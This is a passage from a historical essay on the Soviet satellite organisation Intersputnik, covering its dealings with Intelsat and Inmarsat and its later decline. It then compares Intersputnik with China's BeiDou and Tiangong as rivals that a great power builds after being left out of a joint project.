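There is little evidence that Intersputnik gave countries more bargaining power with Intelsat. American officials worried in 1968 that Intersputnik would attract discontented countries, and this may have made them more willing to compromise over Intelsat's permanent rules. But Europe was pressing for the same changes for its own reasons, and Intersputnik had no working network when Intelsat adopted them. Intelsat cut its prices twelve times between 1975 and 1981, but better technology is enough to explain this, since Intelsat had also halved its charge for a voice circuit in the 1960s, before Intersputnik existed. Neither Downing nor the CIA gives a documented case of a country winning a concession by threatening to use Soviet satellites, which would be much stronger evidence.

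Intersputnik was a real reserve for the Soviet Union, which owned the satellites, the rockets and the orbital positions. It also had room to expand, since by 1983 Moscow had applied for sixteen geostationary positions in the main frequency band and filled only eight. The other members were less secure, because their connection now depended on Moscow instead of Washington. Only a country with access to both systems, such as Algeria, was protected against a refusal by either. The Soviet Union would have had most of its reserve even without Intersputnik, since it built the satellites mainly for its own use. The organisation added foreign earth stations that could work with those satellites.

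The record best supports the symbolic sense. Moscow presented equal votes as an answer to American control, and the early programmes were full of congresses, medals and cosmonauts. Countries usually joined after aligning politically with Moscow, and some joined years before they had a station to use. The symbol had a limited audience, though. In 1982 the People's Alliance, a left-wing party in Iceland, celebrated an experimental showing of Intersputnik's programmes, and a conservative newspaper pointed out that the party had often complained about American television arriving by satellite. No large broadcaster outside the system relayed Intersputnik's programmes regularly until the American news channel CNN signed a contract in 1985.

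## Cooperation with Western systems, and Intersputnik after 1989

The American government had already been using Soviet satellites for seven years when CNN signed its contract in 1985. Those satellites carried one circuit of the "hot line", the emergency link between the leaders in Washington and Moscow, and Intelsat's satellites carried another.

### The hot line

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hot line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. At first it was a telegraph cable with a radio circuit in reserve. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the decision to add satellites partly to doubts about whether the link would survive an accident or attack. A working group at the strategic arms talks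 drew up the plan. The two governments signed it on 30 September 1971, about six weeks after Intelsat's definitive agreements opened for signature and six weeks before Intersputnik's founders concluded their treaty.

The technical terms are in FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union. Each government provided one satellite circuit and built an earth station that could work with the other's satellites.

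| | Intelsat circuit | Molniya circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Earth station in the United States | Washington pays for its use | Washington builds and runs it |
| Earth station in the Soviet Union | Moscow builds and runs it | Moscow pays for its use |
| Transmission by satellite | Washington pays | Moscow pays |

No money passed between the two governments. The Soviet station still needed permission to use Intelsat's satellites, but the annex left this to the American side, which would deal with Intelsat "through a governmental agency or other United States legal entity", a phrase that would have covered Comsat. The CIA noted that the Soviet Union could therefore use Intelsat's facilities without dealing formally with the organisation.

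Using both systems also meant that neither leader had to rely only on satellites the other side controlled. Each government had to give notice before changing its satellites in a way that affected the other's stations.

The satellite circuits did not enter service until January 1978. The two governments then gave up the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup. In July 1984, when relations were poor, they agreed to add fax machines. The U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* again provides for both satellite systems, with Statsionar satellites replacing Molniya. The United States sold the Soviet side the fax machines and encryption equipment. The new service began in 1986.

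The hot line agreement is weak evidence that the two governments could have shared a commercial network, because the line needed very little capacity and both governments badly wanted to avoid an accidental war. The agreement did give Moscow an Intelsat-type station, and Soviet officials soon asked to use its spare capacity commercially.

### States that used both systems

Several countries used both Intelsat and Intersputnik, some of them because of a change of government. Afghanistan joined Intelsat in March 1973, five years before communists took power there. South Vietnam signed Intelsat's definitive agreements on the first day they were open for signature. After unification, the communist government announced in May 1978 that it would keep the membership, according to the United Nations treaty record. Afghanistan and Vietnam both later joined Intersputnik without leaving Intelsat.

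Cuba, Algeria and Iraq also used both systems. Algeria and Iraq were Intelsat members, so they had to follow its consultation procedure. In September 1985 Intelsat's board endorsed requests from Algeria, Iraq and Nicaragua to use Intersputnik until the end of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelsat to Sell and Lease Space on Its System*. At the same meeting it endorsed American reception of programmes from a Soviet Gorizont satellite.

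Algeria had been using Intersputnik since 1979, so the endorsement either renewed an earlier one or came six years late. Either way, Intelsat was not treating Intersputnik as a serious threat, since a few hours of television between Algiers and Moscow could do it little economic harm. Intelsat might have been more concerned about a rival that could take its transatlantic telephone traffic.

The People's Republic of China never joined Intersputnik, which is not surprising given its quarrel with Moscow, but it did join Intelsat. The ITU rule had kept it out of Intelsat in the 1960s, while the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, was a member. Taiwan's withdrawal took effect in December 1976, and the People's Republic joined the following August. Its communist government was evidently willing to accept Intelsat's weighted votes.

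### Inmarsat

The Soviet Union's most important step towards the Western systems was joining Inmarsat, the International Maritime Satellite Organization. Ships far from land had depended on radio, which was often unreliable over long distances. Research in the Soviet Union and elsewhere had suggested that by the 1980s radio would no longer be adequate for safe navigation and managing large fleets. Inmarsat provided satellite links for distress calls, ships' business and private messages.

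The negotiations took place under the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. A panel of experts worked on a draft from 1972 to 1974. A conference in 1975 failed to resolve the remaining differences. A second session in February 1976 settled most of the main terms but left some questions open, including one about voting. The states concluded the convention on 3 September 1976, and it came into force on 16 July 1979. The Soviet Union accepted it in March 1979, according to the United Nations list of parties. Soviet Ukraine, which had its own seat in the United Nations, became a separate party two weeks later.

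American officials had avoided this kind of forum for Intelsat because they expected years of debate without result. The Inmarsat negotiations did take years, but they succeeded, though they concerned a narrower service and the United States was not racing against one of the other negotiators.

Hosková compares the rules of the two organisations. The table sets Inmarsat's beside both versions of Intelsat's.

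| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Inmarsat, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 40% | 25% |
| Votes needed for a major decision | 12.5 more than the largest member holds | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of the votes and a majority of the representatives |
| Separate systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Consultation and a non-binding opinion within six months | Notification and a non-binding opinion within nine months |

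Inmarsat's legal form was much like Intelsat's, with one agreement between states and another between the bodies that invested in the service and ran it. An assembly represented all the states, and a smaller council took most of the practical decisions. The council had 22 seats. The largest investors held 18, and the assembly elected members to the other four to balance the regions, with attention to developing countries.

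The Soviet Union thus accepted in Inmarsat much of what it had denounced in Intelsat. Votes depended on investment, and Article 5 of the convention required the organisation to follow "accepted commercial principles" (copy published by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The American investor was again Comsat. The U.S. Congress had named it in *Public Law 95-564* (1978) as the only body that could represent the United States in Inmarsat's operating agreement.

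The difference was in the size of the shares. Downing gives the United States 23% and the Soviet Union 14%, the two largest holdings. In the Intelsat of 1964, by the CIA's estimate, the United States would have had 122 times as many votes as the Soviet Union. In Inmarsat it had 1.6 times as many. Blocking a decision on the weighted count took more than a third of the votes, so neither power could do it alone, but together they had

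23 + 14 = 37%.

Inmarsat's shares differed from Intelsat's mainly because Inmarsat served ships, and the Soviet Union had a large merchant fleet but few international telephone calls. The 25% limit did not produce this balance, because the American share was already below it, but it did protect other members against a later rise in that share.

Soviet shipping therefore probably explains much of the decision to join. It made the service useful and gave Moscow a fairly large vote, and these two effects are hard to separate. Moscow had at least a partial alternative in its Gorizont satellites, which could also serve ships. But Soviet ships visited foreign ports and might need foreign rescuers, and a purely Soviet network would have been a poor substitute in those situations.

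The Soviet Union may also have joined Inmarsat partly because its delegates helped write the rules, whereas the Americans they met in Geneva in 1964 had offered no concessions on control. Inmarsat's legal form is a much weaker explanation, since Intelsat had a similar one from 1973 and the Soviet Union did not join it until 1991.

Membership also made Inmarsat a possible customer for Soviet industry. In July 1983 the Soviet Union offered to launch an Inmarsat satellite on a Proton rocket for about $24 million, when its American and French competitors were asking $28 million and $30 million. If the launch failed, it would provide a second launch at half price. That same year it completed its first earth station for Inmarsat, in Odessa.

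The Soviet Union also worked with the United States, Canada and France on COSPAS-SARSAT, a satellite system for locating ships and others in distress. According to Downing, it had saved two hundred lives by the end of July 1984.

### The Soviet Union joins Intelsat

The Soviet Union had meanwhile become what Intelsat called a non-owner user. It used Intelsat's satellites and sent observers to meetings, but had no investment or vote. In January 1984 the Soviet communications minister, Vasiliy Shamshin, invited Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, to Moscow. Colino went in March 1985 with his deputy, José Luis Alegrett.

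Intelsat officials gave different accounts of how close the Soviet Union was to joining. *Soviet Space Cooperation* quotes Pelton, then Intelsat's director of strategic policy, as saying that a draft agreement had gone to Moscow and that Soviet membership was pending. But Alegrett told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the proposed memorandum contained "no talk about membership", though he hoped it would eventually lead to membership. Alegrett was right, as the memorandum that Intelsat and the Soviet communications ministry concluded on 27 August 1985 covered only the rights that the Intelsat agreement already gave non-owner users and arrangements for increasing Soviet use. Still, a Soviet ministry was now dealing directly with Intelsat, which the hot line agreement had let Moscow avoid.

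According to *Soviet Space Cooperation*, the talks also give some idea of what Intelsat membership would have meant for the Soviet Union. The country could have invested and earned a return, and it would have had one vote in the Assembly of Parties but no reserved staff posts. American officials worried that membership would give Moscow access to Western technology, but Alegrett answered that Intelsat's existing rules covered this and that members did not automatically get access to its activities.

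The Soviet Union acceded to the Intelsat agreement on 16 May 1991 and became a member on 18 July, five months before the country dissolved. Russia continued the membership after that. The Dutch government's treaty database lists no Soviet or Russian reservation, and the agreement set the same general rules for every member. Moscow therefore seems to have joined on the ordinary terms, with votes that depended on its use of the system.

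These were largely the terms that had been open to the Soviet Union since 1973, so it had won no special settlement by staying out. The changes since then were mostly on the Soviet side. Telephone traffic with the United States had grown very quickly in the late 1980s, and the Soviet government no longer had the same political reasons to avoid a Western organisation. The American share of the votes had probably also fallen as other countries used Intelsat more, which would have weakened the old objection to American control.

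Among Intersputnik's other founders, Romania had already joined Intelsat in 1990. The rest joined between 1992 and 2000, except East Germany, which had become part of an existing member. North Korea joined in May 2001. By then, all four countries that the ITU rule had kept out in the 1960s had entered Intelsat: China and North Korea by accession, and North Vietnam and East Germany by unification with South Vietnam and West Germany.

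### Intersputnik looks for customers

Hosková writes that Intersputnik opened to states outside Comecon in 1989, and gives Algeria, Iraq and India as examples. However, the 1971 treaty already allowed outside users, and Algeria and Iraq both had links by 1984. Hosková's date may be when Intersputnik began to seek paying customers more generally.

AT&T's proposal of December 1989 took nearly three years to be approved. In August 1992 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, allowed AT&T and another American carrier, IDB, to use Intersputnik for communication with Russia. The commission treated Intersputnik as a supplement to Intelsat, and by then Russia belonged to both.

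Intersputnik had 22 members in August 1994, eight more than in 1984. The additional members were Nicaragua, Syria and six former Soviet republics (Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan). Unlike Russia, these republics had to apply for membership. The increase therefore came mostly from the Soviet Union's collapse and did little to extend Intersputnik's political reach.

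Outside use grew more. Zhukov and Veshchunov report that in September 1994 more than 100 "countries or companies" were using the system, including customers in the United States, Britain, Japan and China, and that it had over 40 standard earth stations. Veshchunov worked for Intersputnik, and their count is hard to compare with the thirteen working links of 1984 because it mixes countries with companies. Even so, Intersputnik clearly had many more Western customers than before.

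The financial terms had also changed. A new member paid in 1% of Intersputnik's capital, and had to contribute more only if it used more than 1% of the capacity. Intersputnik guaranteed its members a yearly profit equal to 14% of the capital, which it divided in proportion to their stakes. A member would thus recover its contribution in about

1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1 years.

Members paid the same charges as outsiders, so the attraction of membership was a share of the profit and a vote. The charges now followed world prices closely. Intersputnik could not easily continue the deep discounts of 1981 once it had to attract investors.

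By 1994 Intersputnik also had cooperation agreements with Intelsat, Inmarsat, the European satellite organisation Eutelsat and its Arab counterpart, Arabsat. The CIA had suggested in 1972 that Moscow might one day seek a formal arrangement between Intersputnik and Intelsat.

Intersputnik formed a joint venture with Lockheed Martin in June 1997 to obtain modern satellites without asking its member governments to pay for them. Its satellites operated under the name Lockheed Martin Intersputnik, or LMI. Asia Broadcast Satellite (ABS), a commercial operator, acquired the venture in September 2006.

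Intersputnik then went back to depending on other owners' satellites. In a notice from when it had 26 members, it offered capacity on the satellites of ABS, Eutelsat, Intelsat and SES, on Azerbaijan's Azerspace, and on the Russian Express and Yamal series. It was reselling Intelsat's capacity rather than competing with it, but it depended less on Moscow than in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was its only possible supplier.

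### Intelsat becomes a private company

Intelsat changed its form more radically than Intersputnik did. By the 1990s private operators were competing with it in international satellite services, and they complained that a treaty organisation had unfair advantages. Gleason, an official of the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, testified in 1997 that the US government wanted to restructure both Intelsat and Inmarsat to increase competition. Gleason also said that Intelsat had been created partly to counter the Soviet Union's early dominance in space. By 1997 Russia had been a member for six years, so this reason for keeping governments in charge had disappeared.

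A U.S. Senate committee report published shortly before the privatisation argued that no competitor in a mature market should have the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, and that Intelsat should take the same commercial form as its rivals. It also argued that Comsat should become an ordinary company.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and SES of Luxembourg has owned it since July 2025. The 1971 treaty stayed in force after the satellites passed to the company, so Bulgaria could still withdraw from it in 2012.

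Intersputnik also considered its commercial future in the 1990s, but it remained a treaty organisation. This may have been partly because it relied on orbital positions held by its member governments. A private Intersputnik would have had few satellites to sell and no secure right to those positions.

### Departures from Intersputnik

Intersputnik kept most of its Central European members after 1989, although they no longer had political reasons to belong. Members still had practical reasons to stay, because the equipment worked, the connections with the former Soviet republics were useful, and membership cost little. Slovakia left after the division of Czechoslovakia, but the Czech Republic stayed. Germany continued East Germany's membership, and according to Hosková this was the only intergovernmental organisation in which it did so.

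Intersputnik also continued to gain members. Satellite Today's *Azerbaijan Joins Intersputnik* (2004) counted Azerbaijan as the 25th, and Satellite Markets' *Intersputnik Joins the Global Satellite Operators Association* (2022) put the total at 26. The second article reported on 15 February, nine days before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that Intersputnik had become a full member of the industry's main international association.

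Germany's membership ended on 24 July 2023, and the Bundestag received a bill to repeal the German law on Intersputnik. Poland announced in March 2025 that the 1976 agreement on Intersputnik's legal privileges no longer applied to it, and its membership ended on 12 August 2025. The Czech Republic announced in February 2025 that it would leave, and Bulgaria did so on 18 December 2025. The war in Ukraine is the obvious explanation for four departures in such a short time, but governments may also have seen little commercial reason to stay in an organisation that resold capacity they could buy elsewhere.

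| Founder of Intersputnik | Joined Intelsat | Position in Intersputnik, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 1996 | Leaving |
| Cuba | 2000 | Member |
| Czechoslovakia | 1992 | Slovakia left in the 1990s; Czech Republic leaving |
| East Germany | Through reunification | Germany left in 2023 |
| Hungary | 1994 | Member |
| Mongolia | 1997 | Member |
| Poland | 1993 | Left in 2025 |
| Romania | 1990 | Member |
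| Soviet Union | 1991 | Russia is a member |

Ukraine's position is less clear. Hosková wrote in 1995 that Ukraine had stopped taking part in Intersputnik because it had joined Intelsat, but the Dutch database does not list it as a party to the Intelsat agreement. Ukraine was also missing from Intersputnik's membership lists of 1992 and 1994. Yet by 1999 it had provided three orbital positions for Intersputnik's use, so it was cooperating with the organisation whether or not it had formally joined. More recent lists include it as a member in the process of leaving, but give no date.

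Intersputnik has 25 members as of 2026, including Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine. If all three complete their withdrawal and nobody else joins, it will have 22, as it did in 1994. Hungary and Romania would then be its only members in the European Union.

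## What the case shows about monopolies that exclude a great power

The history of Intersputnik seems to support four general claims about an excluded power, meaning any great power outside a joint project, whatever the reason. The claims are that exclusion causes the power to build a rival, that a rival which starts late stays small, that even a small rival constrains the monopoly by giving its customers an alternative, and that a small rival does no harm. MacAskill and Hadshar do not present these as general rules. But they list Intersputnik's late start and small size among the signs that Intelsat achieved its aims, and readers could conclude from this that other rivals would fare the same way.

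### Whether exclusion caused the rival

Exclusion caused Intersputnik only if the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat because of the terms the Americans offered, and probably would not have built its own system if it had joined. The evidence for the first condition is fair, since Moscow objected to the terms before they were final, although it also had little use for the service. The evidence for the second is much weaker.

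Soviet plans for satellite television are older than Intelsat. According to Downing, the Technical Council of the Soviet communications ministry put proposals for relaying colour television from space into the country's seven-year plan in January 1959. This was more than two years before Kennedy committed the United States to a global system and more than five before the interim agreements. In June 1961 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced that space communication had high priority and made clear that television came before telephone calls. The first Molniya reached orbit eight months after the interim agreements, too soon for its designers to have started work in response to them.

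Soviet spending also suggests that the motives for building the satellites were domestic. In a 1970 memorandum, the CIA estimated that the Molniya programme had cost $700 million to $750 million at American prices, and that total spending on Soviet communications satellites would pass $1 billion by the end of 1972. The only station the Soviet Union had built abroad, in Mongolia, cost at most $1.5 million, or about 0.2% of the programme's cost. The CIA also called Intersputnik a "paper tiger" whose name even Soviet officials seldom mentioned. A government that had built its satellites mainly to compete with Intelsat would surely have spent more on foreign stations.

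Exclusion explains more about Intersputnik as an organisation, but not everything. In April 1965 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, invited other socialist states to cooperate in space research, long-distance radio communication and television. The research side became Interkosmos, a programme that later flew cosmonauts from allied countries. Moscow evidently wanted to share space projects with its allies even in fields where no American-led organisation had kept it out, so it would probably have arranged some sharing of satellites anyway. Without the exclusion, it would have had less reason to invite the whole world to join or to make equal voting the main attraction.

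Time magazine gave a different explanation in the late 1960s. It reported that Intelsat, which then linked 62 countries, was so successful that Moscow had decided to bid for part of the business. This is doubtful as the main motive, because the television tariff Intersputnik later charged could not have paid for the satellites.

Some Intelsat members still wanted separate systems. Canada and France, both founding members, were planning their own satellites by 1968. The Soviet Union kept building communications satellites after it joined Inmarsat in 1979, so it would almost certainly have had Molniya and Orbita even if it had joined Intelsat in 1964. Exclusion explains Intersputnik's charter and publicity fairly well, but very little about why the Soviet Union built its satellites.

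### Why Intersputnik stayed small

Intersputnik started late, had weaker satellites and fewer countries to call, and was closely associated with one political bloc. It had all these handicaps at once, so the case does not directly show how much each one mattered, though some comparisons help.

The main regional satellite systems were Eutelsat, Arabsat and Indonesia's Palapa, which also served some of Indonesia's neighbours. All three began service after Intersputnik and still grew. MacAskill and Hadshar date Intelsat's competition with regional systems to the 1980s. It helped that these systems could buy Western satellites and that their customers were close together and communicated a lot with each other. Intersputnik's late start hurt it more because it was trying to sell much the same worldwide service as Intelsat to countries that already had Intelsat antennas.

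Weaker satellites were probably not the main obstacle either, since only countries close to Moscow joined after the Gorizont improved coverage from 1979. This evidence is incomplete, because the Gorizont improved coverage much more than capacity or lifetime.

Intelsat's larger network was a strong attraction, but a country did not have to choose between the two systems. Algeria, for example, used both. In 1984 Intersputnik could connect it with twelve other countries. Three of them, Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam, also belonged to Intelsat, and the Soviet Union and Cuba used Intelsat's satellites too, so at most seven were reachable only through Intersputnik. For a country without special ties to Moscow, a second earth station to use Intersputnik would have added almost nothing.

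Intersputnik gained its members through political ties, which also limited how many it could attract. As Siddiqi recounts, eight equatorial states (Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire) claimed in the Bogotá Declaration of 1976 that their territory extended up to the geostationary orbit, which would have undermined the legal basis of a system like Intelsat's. Equal voting was supposed to attract discontented countries like these, but none of them had joined Intersputnik by 1984. The declaration threatened Soviet geostationary satellites as much as American ones, so Moscow was not an obvious ally.

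A fifth cause was a lack of Soviet effort. In 1970 the CIA saw little sign that the Soviet Union was willing to commit the resources to make Intersputnik a real rival. It suggested that Moscow might be waiting for its new satellites or decide that cooperating with Intelsat was more useful. Moscow later gave stations and credit to allies, but it never offered the thousands of telephone circuits a serious competitor needed.

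The Soviet domestic network, by contrast, grew quickly. In mid-1970 it had 29 Orbita stations, and a senior official expected to add six to eight a year. At that rate there would have been 41 to 45 by mid-1972, when Intelsat's whole network had a little over 50 earth stations. Most Orbita stations could only receive, so the two networks were far from equal. Still, most Soviet satellite communications were outside Intersputnik, so its size was a poor measure of them.

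The record therefore supports only the narrower claim that a late rival is likely to attract few outside customers if it offers a similar service on a smaller network, especially if its sponsor has other priorities. Low Soviet effort and political ties probably explain who joined Intersputnik, and the size of Intelsat's network explains why few others did.

### American concessions, 1969–1971

American officials feared Intersputnik's influence, but the surviving papers show that they saw this as a reason not to offer better terms. This is evidence against the idea that fear of losing members to Intersputnik contributed to the American concessions in the definitive agreements.

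In the autumn of 1968, European governments proposed that a single country, or a compact group of countries with economic or cultural ties, should have the right to its own regional satellite system. It would first consult Intelsat about technical and economic compatibility but would not need Intelsat's approval. J. J. O'Malley of the White House telecommunications office described the proposal in *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968). Comsat's representative, John Johnson, wanted to vote for it. O'Malley wanted to vote against it, partly because a world of regional systems would make it easier for the Soviet Union to launch Intersputnik. His superior, James O'Connell, made the same argument against the concession in a memorandum the next day.

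The Europeans nevertheless got most of what they had proposed, including consultation without a veto. This is good evidence that their bargaining produced the concession.

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969 and chaired the conference, gave a similar account in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). The United States came to the talks wanting only a single system and had to compromise. Washburn said the main pressure for regional systems came from the European Space Conference, through which European governments coordinated their space plans, and he remembered France as the most difficult negotiator. The delegates argued for weeks about regional systems. They also argued for a long time about whether to punish members that ignored Intelsat's findings, and decided against sanctions.

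The talks lasted 27 months. Japan and Australia put together a package in 1970 that settled many disputes, and a smaller package in the spring of 1971 settled most of the rest. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. According to Washburn, Comsat's managers accepted that they could not keep control of an organisation growing this fast. Washburn was an American negotiator looking back after fourteen years, and he had little reason to give Moscow credit, but his account fits the documents of 1968.

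Intersputnik may still have had a small effect. Its offer of equal votes was public from August 1968, and it gave smaller countries an argument for a larger role in Intelsat. O'Connell wrote in November that the United States had come up with the idea of a general assembly to give small members some sense of participation. He did not connect this with Moscow, and he wanted to keep the assembly weak. The 1964 interim agreements had also provided for a later renegotiation, and they came three years before the first draft of Intersputnik. The concessions would very probably have been much the same without Intersputnik.

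### Intelsat's prices

Intersputnik evidently put little pressure on Intelsat's prices. In 1981 Intelsat charged about 2.7 times as much as Intersputnik for an hour of television. If Intelsat had needed to match the Soviet offer, the gap should have been small on routes that both could serve. Asian news organisations had complained at a conference in New Delhi in 1980 that satellite tariffs for television and news were higher for Pacific countries than for Europe, so Intersputnik's low prices had not solved their problem.

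Cables were a more serious threat. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the American government worried in the 1960s that a large increase in cable capacity would ruin Intelsat's prospects, so it pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables wherever both were feasible. By the 1990s fibre-optic cables had taken Intelsat's business in telephone calls between fixed points. Intelsat had to charge every country the same price for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they also fell in poor ones.

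Rival satellites had less effect on telephone prices, in part because Washington protected Intelsat. The Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, criticised a 1985 policy that let private satellite systems compete with Intelsat but kept them out of the public telephone network. Regional systems could still take television and other traffic.

Competition can also raise a monopoly's prices. Suppose its satellites cost $100 million a year and carry 10,000 circuits, so it must charge $10,000 per circuit to cover its costs. If a rival takes a fifth of the circuits and the costs stay the same, the remaining customers must pay $12,500 per circuit. In 1983 the CIA thought this might happen to Intelsat as regional and national systems took its customers, and that higher fees would make the Soviet offer more attractive. Intersputnik was not the main competitor then or in the 1990s, when Intelsat's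 prices fell because it had to match its competitors' prices and technical progress kept reducing costs.

### Who gained and who lost

Intelsat itself lost very little. In the mid-1980s Intersputnik carried at most 2,920 hours of television a year. Even if all of it would otherwise have gone over Intelsat's satellites at the 1981 price, counted once for each hour, the lost revenue would have been

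2,920 × 6,400 ≈ 18.7 million gold francs,

or about $7.3 million. The real loss must have been smaller, since the members would have sent much of this television by land or not at all.

The effect on the smaller members is harder to judge. In 1970 the CIA thought that belonging to Intersputnik probably kept other communist countries from applying to Intelsat. If so, Poland and Hungary lost about twenty years of Intelsat membership, which would have given them a small vote, a return on their capital, and perhaps more direct circuits to the West. But Intersputnik's treaty did not forbid joint membership, and Afghanistan and Vietnam belonged to both organizations. The real restraint was Soviet political control, which would have existed without Intersputnik. Members did gain cheap television links and, in some cases, earth stations they could not otherwise have afforded. Depending on Moscow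 for satellites was another disadvantage, although most members depended on Moscow for more important things.

Soviet satellites also took up room in the geostationary orbit. By 1983, Moscow had applied for eight positions that it had not filled, and four of these were labelled "for international cooperation". Reserving positions this way could have made it harder for other countries to find one, but the CIA did not name a country that had to go without.

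The American reaction may have done more damage than Intersputnik did. O'Connell defended launch restrictions partly because of Intersputnik, and those restrictions affected America's own allies. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch the Franco-German Symphonie as an experimental satellite. A French official told the American embassy in Paris that he regretted how narrowly Washington defined "experimental", since the definition seemed to exclude even regular government traffic. The United States launched Symphonie in 1974 on condition that its owners not use it commercially. European governments had decided in 1973 to develop the Ariane rocket, partly to avoid this kind of dependence. By 1983 the CIA described Ariane as the main Western competitor to the American space shuttle. Intersputnik was only a small part of the cause, since the United States would have adopted much the same launch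 policy anyway to protect Intelsat.

Intersputnik did little harm because satellite television rarely endangers anyone outside the network that carries it. Its small size had little to do with this, since a rival with even a small stock of a dangerous weapon can do enormous harm.

### BeiDou and Galileo

China's BeiDou satellite navigation system has become one of the largest in the world, although China was once a partner in Europe's Galileo. A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver calculates where it is from the delays of several such signals. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has four unknowns, three for its position and one for the error in its clock.

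China approved the first BeiDou programme in 1994. In late 2000 it launched two satellites, which served only the region around China. In October 2003 it agreed to join Galileo, which the European Union was developing as an alternative to the American Global Positioning System (GPS), and promised €200 million. But the Europeans reserved Galileo's encrypted government signal for themselves. When private financing for Galileo collapsed in 2007, the EU took over the cost and largely closed the main contracts to Chinese companies. Chinese officials reportedly complained that they had paid without getting a say.

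The timing suggests that this quarrel did not start the Chinese programme. China had applied for frequencies for a larger system in April 2000, more than three years before it joined Galileo, and international rules gave it seven years to begin using them. It approved the second generation of BeiDou in August 2004, while the partnership was still new, and launched the first satellite of that generation in April 2007, within days of the deadline. China's armed forces also had a strong reason to want navigation signals that no foreign government could switch off, which a share in Galileo would not have given them.

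The failed partnership may have affected how quickly China built its own satellite navigation system and how large that system became. China opened a service for Asia and the Pacific in December 2012 and completed a global system of thirty satellites in 2020, about as many as GPS has. Without the quarrel, it might have stopped at a regional system and relied on Galileo elsewhere, though its military interests make this unlikely.

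BeiDou also avoided the problem that kept Intersputnik small, because a navigation signal, unlike a telephone network, works equally well for one user or a billion. A phone can also use several systems at once, so phone makers could add BeiDou at very little cost without giving up GPS. The receiver has to solve for one more unknown, the difference between the two systems' clocks, but it gains many more satellites, which helps among tall buildings. From 2013, the Chinese government also required BeiDou receivers on some commercial vehicles, and China's huge home market made the system worth supporting everywhere.

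China chose frequencies for BeiDou that overlapped with those Europe wanted for its encrypted signal, and the two sides argued about it for years. A rival system can thus cause trouble for a joint project without taking any of its users.

### Tiangong and the International Space Station

People often cite China's space station, Tiangong, as a rival that exclusion created. In April 2011 the US Congress prohibited NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically authorised it. Congress has kept this rule, the Wolf Amendment, in force since. Five months after it passed, China launched Tiangong-1, a small laboratory for practising dockings. China assembled the present three-module station between April 2021 and November 2022.

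The Wolf Amendment cannot have caused China's space station programme, which is much older. China's leaders approved a crewed space programme in September 1992, with a space station as its third and last stage. They approved construction of the station in September 2010, seven months before the amendment.

China's exclusion began before 2011, however. China was not among the fifteen governments that signed the agreement on the International Space Station (ISS) in January 1998. In October 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that China hoped to take part, but the United States was unwilling. China might have accepted a role in the ISS as a supplement to its own station, or perhaps as a reason to build a smaller one. The 2011 law did not create the Chinese programme, but it made such a bargain much harder to reach and so probably helped to keep the two programmes apart.

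The United States, by contrast, invited Russia into the ISS project in 1993, when Russia was planning a successor to its Mir station. The central module of that successor became part of the ISS, and Russia did not build a separate station. A joint project can evidently absorb a rival programme by including the power behind it, at least when that power is short of money, as Russia was.

Tiangong is large compared with anything Intersputnik owned, but it has only about a sixth of the mass of the ISS and normally carries three people, while the ISS carries seven. Foreign participation is also modest. In 2019 China and the United Nations selected nine experiments for the station, involving institutions in 17 countries. Tiangong did not need partners to succeed, because a laboratory in orbit is useful to its owner even if nobody else takes part.

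### When a rival grows

| | Intersputnik | BeiDou | Tiangong |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plans began | 1959, for satellite television | 1994 | 1992 |
| Relation to the joint project | Soviet Union declined to join Intelsat in 1964 | China joined Galileo in 2003; partnership failed within a few years | ISS partners left China out in 1998; US law restricted cooperation from 2011 |
| Other users needed for it to be valuable | Yes, for international traffic | No | No |
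| Size reached | 13 working links in 1984, against more than 120 countries served by Intelsat | 30 satellites in 2020, about as many as GPS | Three modules in 2022, about a sixth of the mass of the ISS |

The comparison somewhat favours the Chinese programmes, because BeiDou and Tiangong are national systems and Intersputnik was an international organisation. The closer Soviet equivalent is the network of Molniya and Statsionar satellites, which served a very large country and did not stay small. All three powers' programmes in the table began and grew to meet domestic needs. Intersputnik also needed foreign customers, and it failed to attract enough of them.

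A rival seems more likely to grow when the excluded power has a large use for the technology at home and will pay for it over decades. It also helps if the technology is valuable without a large network of users, or if people can cheaply use both systems. Political ties matter less when the service works without foreign members. The rival must also narrow the quality gap. Chinese navigation satellites became good enough that phone makers had no reason to leave them out, while Soviet satellites in the 1980s still wore out after about two years.

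The comparison also depends on how long each rival had. Intersputnik had thirteen working links in 1984, seventeen years after its first draft. Seventeen years after China approved BeiDou, at the end of 2011, the system was only starting a trial service in its own region, and seventeen years after the 1992 decision China had no space station. An observer at either point could have concluded that the Chinese rival would stay small. BeiDou took 26 years to become global and Tiangong took 30 to complete, but the Soviet Union dissolved 24 years after the first Intersputnik draft. More time might not have helped Intersputnik much, since the Soviet Union had already had satellites and rockets for most of that period and had put little effort into winning foreign customers.

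Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. The Chinese programmes differed from Intersputnik in nearly all of them, so any one condition, or several together, could account for the result. Even four conditions, each either present or absent, could combine in sixteen ways, and three cases can illustrate at most three of those. Both Chinese programmes also took place during the same period of rapid economic growth, which could explain much of their success.

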